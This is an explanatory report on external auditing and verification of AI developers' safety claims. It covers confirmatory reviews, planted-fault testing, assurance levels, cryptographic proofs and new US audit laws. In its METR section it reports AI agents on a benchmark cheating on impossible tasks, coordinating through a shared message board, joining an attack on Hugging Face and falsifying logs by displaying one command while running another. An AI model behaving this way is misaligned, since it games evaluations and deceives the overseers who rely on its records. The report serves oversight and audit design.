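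All the reviewers in this arrangement work for the company, like the members of Boeing's delegated unit, but no regulator has to approve them or protect them from interference. The guidelines also cover only training, not release. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had also introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced from research to internal use, and from there to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

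OpenAI has also proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says the level would depend largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published perplexity values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A developer that measures its own perplexity would partly control when it has to produce a safety case, much as an aircraft maker's hazard ratings influence which assumptions the FAA must validate.

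### When a model drafts the safety case

A language model can write a fluent safety case in minutes, and fluency makes gaps in the argument harder to see. For the medicines chatbot, the main claim would be that it does not give dangerous advice at an unacceptable rate. This depends on at least four smaller claims:

1. The questions resemble those that customers will ask, including rare and badly worded ones.
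2. The grader finds nearly all dangerous answers.
3. The company tested the same version that it will sell.
4. The remaining failure rate is acceptable.

A drafting model might support the second claim by citing Bloom's correlation of 0.86 with human judges. The source is relevant, but the researchers measured the correlation on other behaviours, and it does not show how many dangerous doses the grader misses. An employee who checked the citation would find the number in the source, and would notice the mistake only if she also asked whether the number supports this particular claim.

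The pipeline can include some safeguards against unsupported claims. Petri's judge must extract quotations from the transcript before it writes a summary, and Anthropic found that this substantially reduced invented details. A developer could similarly require its drafting model to link each statement to specific test results. These safeguards do not catch omissions, because a missing scenario leaves nothing to quote.

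The fourth claim requires human judgment in any case. A model can calculate that the chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 5,000, but a person has to decide whether customers should bear that risk, preferably before the results come in. If the drafting model has the result before it writes the justification, it can nearly always produce a plausible reason why one in 5,000 is low enough.

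## Checking the developer's evidence from outside

When the medicine chatbot's developer submits a safety case that reads well and cites real numbers, an outsider can check it in two ways, which find different mistakes. In a confirmatory review, the outsider examines the developer's own tests, data and reasoning and decides whether they support the conclusion. In an independent re-test, the outsider designs or runs a test itself.

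### Confirmatory review and independent re-test

Suppose the developer claims that its chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 5,000. A reviewer with the full records might find that the report omits 400 of the 20,000 logged answers, or that the company tested an older version than the one it sells. She can find both problems without asking the chatbot any questions. But if none of the 20,000 questions covers a particular danger, she will notice the gap only if she knows enough about medicines to look for it.

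A re-test can reveal such a danger. If a pharmacist writes 500 new questions, many in the voice of confused parents, and the chatbot answers ten of them dangerously, the claimed rate clearly does not hold for questions like these. But if all 500 answers are safe, the true rate could still be about 0.6 per cent, 30 times the claimed rate, because a chatbot with that failure rate would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.994⁵⁰⁰) of answering every question safely. A small re-test can therefore refute a claim about rare failures, but to confirm one, the outsider needs either a much larger test or a careful review of the developer's own.

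An outsider can also rerun the developer's test, which exposes invented results but probably repeats the grader's mistakes.

A company can assign a confirmatory review to an internal audit team that reports to the board and not to the managers whose work it checks. The team can read everything without negotiating over trade secrets, and can ask about abandoned runs while people still remember them. A regulator could use the team's findings to decide where to look, as FDA inspectors can now do with device makers' internal audits, but should not treat them as an outside opinion, because the review is still first-party assessment.

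### METR's six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, led to an unusually well-documented outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

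OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave messages for one another, and began to work together.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the planned remedies. METR could therefore help establish what had happened, but a regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume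 similar work would also need answers to the excluded questions.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

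METR then checked the new set for gaps. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good technique for anyone who depends on a developer for documents, because it uses one record to test whether another is complete. The technique works only if the developer did not select both records in the same way.

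The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. METR also corrected some of its early conclusions. For example, it had first taken "PHASEONE" in the messages for a project stage, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. METR did not confirm or contest OpenAI's report on the incident, which it had not seen before publication and had not agreed to check.

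METR declared several limits:

- **The main model was unavailable.** OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not give the same model solvable tasks, for example, and see whether it still joined an attack. Their work on it was therefore a review of records and not a re-test.
- **Agents had falsified some of the records.** In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had made the system show one command while running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
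- **AI did most of the reading.** The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data and another invented differences between two datasets. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not exclude the possibility that the model had misled it.
- **OpenAI could redact non-public information.** It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, for example. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

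METR's case shows that an outside investigator can depend on a company without receiving a fee from it. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It still had a reason to be tactful, because it needs companies to keep inviting it. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging invitations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

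A LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after an aircraft accident. METR also wants more than it got here. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

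### Levels of assurance and levels of access

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor could have missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level and duration | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
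| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, safety cases, staff interviews | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
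| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models and records, continuous monitoring | The company did no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

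Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving it and that the sampled areas are typical of the rest. TÜV Rheinland in effect assumed the same about PIP. An AAL-2 audit could expose a developer that is careless or reports only its favourable results, but one that keeps a second set of records might pass.

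Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a separate scale with confusingly similar initials. Their access levels describe what an evaluator receives:

- **AL1:** the evaluator can question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information. This supports basic assurance, for instance about a minor update.
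- **AL2:** the evaluator also gets some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible word, and substantial information about how the company built and tested it. This supports more targeted tests of a model with significantly greater abilities.
- **AL3:** the evaluator gets full access to the internals, can retrain the model, and receives comprehensive information. This probably allows the most accurate assessment, and may suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

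They match the three levels to the three meanings of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which leaves the details open. This is their reading, not an official one.

An evaluator at AL1 could test whether the program that ranks job applicants penalises older ones by changing the graduation dates on CVs and measuring the effect on the ranking. The evaluator would need AL3 to switch off the components that the developer says cause the penalty.

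Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as three separate things. A single level could not describe the position of METR's investigators, who had far more information than most evaluators get but no access to the main model and only six days on site. Such short periods are not unusual. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

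### Planting faults

An auditor who reads a pipeline's results cannot easily tell how many dangers the pipeline missed. Planted-fault testing measures this directly. Developers have used it to test their own methods, as the Bloom team did with its ten quirks, but the result is more convincing if an outsider plants the faults:

1. The outsider writes a set of faults, such as dangerous answers about medicines, and keeps the list secret.
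2. It mixes them at random into the material that the developer's process normally handles.
3. The developer runs the process as usual, without knowing which items are planted.
4. The outsider counts how many planted faults the process found, and how many harmless items it wrongly flagged.

The arithmetic is the same as for the pharmacists' 60 dangerous answers. If the process finds all 59 planted faults, the outsider can say with 95 per cent confidence that the process's miss rate is below 5 per cent (0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8 per cent). Fifty-eight faults would be just too few (0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1 per cent). If the process misses one fault, the outsider needs 93 trials to support the same statement. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, the outsider needs 299 trials without a miss.

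The trials have to be independent. Suppose the outsider plants 60 faults that are really 12 different errors, each worded in five ways, and the process always catches either all five versions of an error or none. The test then contains only 12 independent trials, and catching every fault shows only that the miss rate is below about 22 per cent.

The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones, which may be subtler than anything a pharmacist invents. One remedy is to plant real errors from earlier versions of the product or from competing products. Even these provide little evidence about a kind of failure nobody has seen yet.

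If planted and real faults are equally easy to find, the test also gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. For example, if a process finds three quarters of the planted faults (45 of 60) and 15 real faults, the product probably had about 20 real faults, of which about five remain.

An outsider who plants dangerous answers just before the grading step tests only the grader. To test the whole pipeline, the outsider has to alter the chatbot itself, perhaps by training it to give the wrong dose of one drug, and let the pipeline generate its own questions. If none of the questions cover that drug, the pipeline will miss the fault even with a perfect grader. Running 59 altered chatbots through 20,000 questions each would produce 1.18 million answers. A pipeline can handle that many, but the outsider needs permission to retrain the model, and that permission belongs to AL3.

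### Technical proofs

Some techniques from cryptography and computer security let a developer prove facts about a test without asking outsiders to trust its word, and four of them are especially relevant.

A tamper-evident log gives each entry a fingerprint, a short number that software calculates from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint. Changing one old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an auditor each evening, the auditor can detect any later change to that day's records.

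In a replay, the auditor reruns a recorded test with the same model, inputs and settings. Small computing differences can change a few words of the output, so the auditor has to decide in advance how much difference to accept. The auditor does not need to replay every test. If a developer invented one record in 20, a random sample of 59 would include at least one invented record 95 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for planted faults.

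Attested hardware is a chip that contains a secret key from its manufacturer. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software and the model loaded onto it, then uses the key to sign a statement containing that fingerprint. The auditor can compare the signed fingerprint with that of the model on sale.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model's weights and then prove that the model with this fingerprint scored 96 per cent on a given test, without showing the weights to anyone outside the company.

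| Technique | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the record since the auditor received the fingerprint | Whether the record was true when the system wrote it |
| Replay | The model really gives the recorded answers | Whether the grades are right |
| Attested hardware | This software and this model ran on a genuine chip | Whether somebody has tampered with the chip or stolen its key |
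| Zero-knowledge proof | The model with this fingerprint produced this score | Whether customers get the same model |

One of OpenAI's agents showed why the first gap can matter when it made the system display a false command. A tamper-evident log would have preserved that false entry intact. The logging therefore has to run somewhere the system under test cannot reach.

None of the four shows that the developer chose the right test or reported every run. A proof that the chatbot scored 96 per cent is worthless if the questions leave out children's doses. The developer could also do ten runs and prove only the best result.

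An auditor can look for omissions in the records of large training runs by comparing the available computing power with the logged work, much as an auditor at PIP could have compared gel purchases with production. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the logged work adds up to 650,000, the developer has to explain the other 70,000. This does not help with the chatbot's safety tests, since a run of 20,000 short answers might use a few dozen chip-hours, too few to notice in the total. An auditor who suspects selective reporting of small tests would do better to test the system with new questions that the developer could not have rehearsed.

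The more advanced techniques are also not ready for routine use on large models. Charnock and colleagues write that privacy-preserving tools, including zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer), probably have to become more efficient and less burdensome first. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for AAL-4, where auditors would also take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

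### Who appoints and pays the checker in the United States

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California passed two laws on AI auditors in September, and a federal bill is before the House of Representatives.

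| Measure | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Who appoints and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year, for the largest | The developer retains the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Law; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | A developer that wants an assessment may pay for it at market rates |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | No | Sets rules for auditors, not for their appointment |
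| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Yes, for the largest | The developer would retain a licensed organisation |

The Illinois audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls and identifies material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must also give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

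The audit is a confirmatory review. The Act requires each developer to write its own safety framework, set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and follow the framework. An auditor could find that a developer complied because it ran every test it had promised, even if a better test would have revealed a danger. The framework must provide for third-party evaluators, who might run such a test, but the developer also writes that part of the framework.

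California's SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), bars them from accepting payment that depends on the result and requires them to be free from the assessed company's control. Developers do not have to use one, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which describes the framework as voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

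AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 2029 without registering, and the public can report misconduct through the registry. An auditor may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. That rule was better, because an auditor who hopes to join the client soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient during it. California's own law on frontier models does not require an independent audit, so for now the largest developers do not have to hire a registered auditor there.

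The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has a pilot scheme under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

Evaluators can also be embedded in the laboratory to work beside the developer's staff for months or years. METR's visits were a brief version of this. An embedded evaluator can see a test being abandoned and ask the engineer why, whereas an annual auditor would have to reconstruct the event from the records. But she may come to think like her colleagues, and a company that invited her voluntarily can ask her to leave. Her contract therefore needs to settle who pays her, what she may publish and who is told if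 the company ends her access. AAL-3 describes a version with stronger protection, in which the company does not pay the auditors and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports.

### Developers choosing their own referees

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verification organisations would typically be chosen and paid by the developers they certify. The essay treats SB 813 as having failed, but the governor signed it on 9 September without the liability shield the essay describes. The objection still applies to the enacted law, which allows the assessed company to pay the verification organisation.

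SB 813's ban on payment by results removes the crudest incentive to be lenient, but a strict auditor can still lose the next contract. That risk matters more in AI than in most industries because there are so few clients. An auditor with five equal-sized clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Supporters of private verification expect competition to improve technical standards, which may happen if developers want a reputation for safety. If they mainly want a certificate, competition will favour lenient auditors, as it seems to have done among pollution auditors in Gujarat.

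Licensing gives the auditor a reason not to be lenient, but only if someone would find out. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. If this body also repeated a random sample of audits, it would provide the equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks.

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and estimates the chance of a full claim at one in 1,000 a year. If the true chance is one in 100, the insurer is undercharging by about $9 million a year. It would therefore gain from spending $1 million on a thorough audit, and would want the audit to be accurate.

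Insurance works less well for the worst outcomes. If an accident causes $100 billion of damage and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has little financial reason to care about the rest. Insurers also learn from claims, which may be rare. With five insured developers, each with a one in 100 chance of a claim each year, there would be one claim every 20 years on average, by which time the models would have changed completely. Some insurers may not want the business at all. Brundage and colleagues mention pending requests from insurers to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurance could still supplement audits for frequent, moderate harms.

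One practical reason for developers to want a say in who checks them is that auditors need the right expertise. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not yet exist. A state official who assigned auditors at random might send an accountant to judge a biological weapons test. But the state could avoid this by approving a list of qualified auditors for each subject and assigning one from it, so the need for expertise is not a reason to let the developer choose.

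Secrecy is a stronger concern, because an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. An evaluator who can retrain a model could also remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of every file opened. Developers could also have a right to object to an auditor with a specific conflict of interest, as they can when the European Commission appoints an expert.

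The share of revenue that an audit would take depends heavily on the developer's size. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million a year for the higher levels. For a company just above the Illinois revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. For a recruitment software company with $2 million in annual revenue, even a $300,000 audit would take 15 per cent. Such a company would need a narrower check, perhaps using 59 planted faults and a few hundred new CVs, which a small laboratory could run without access to the model's internals.
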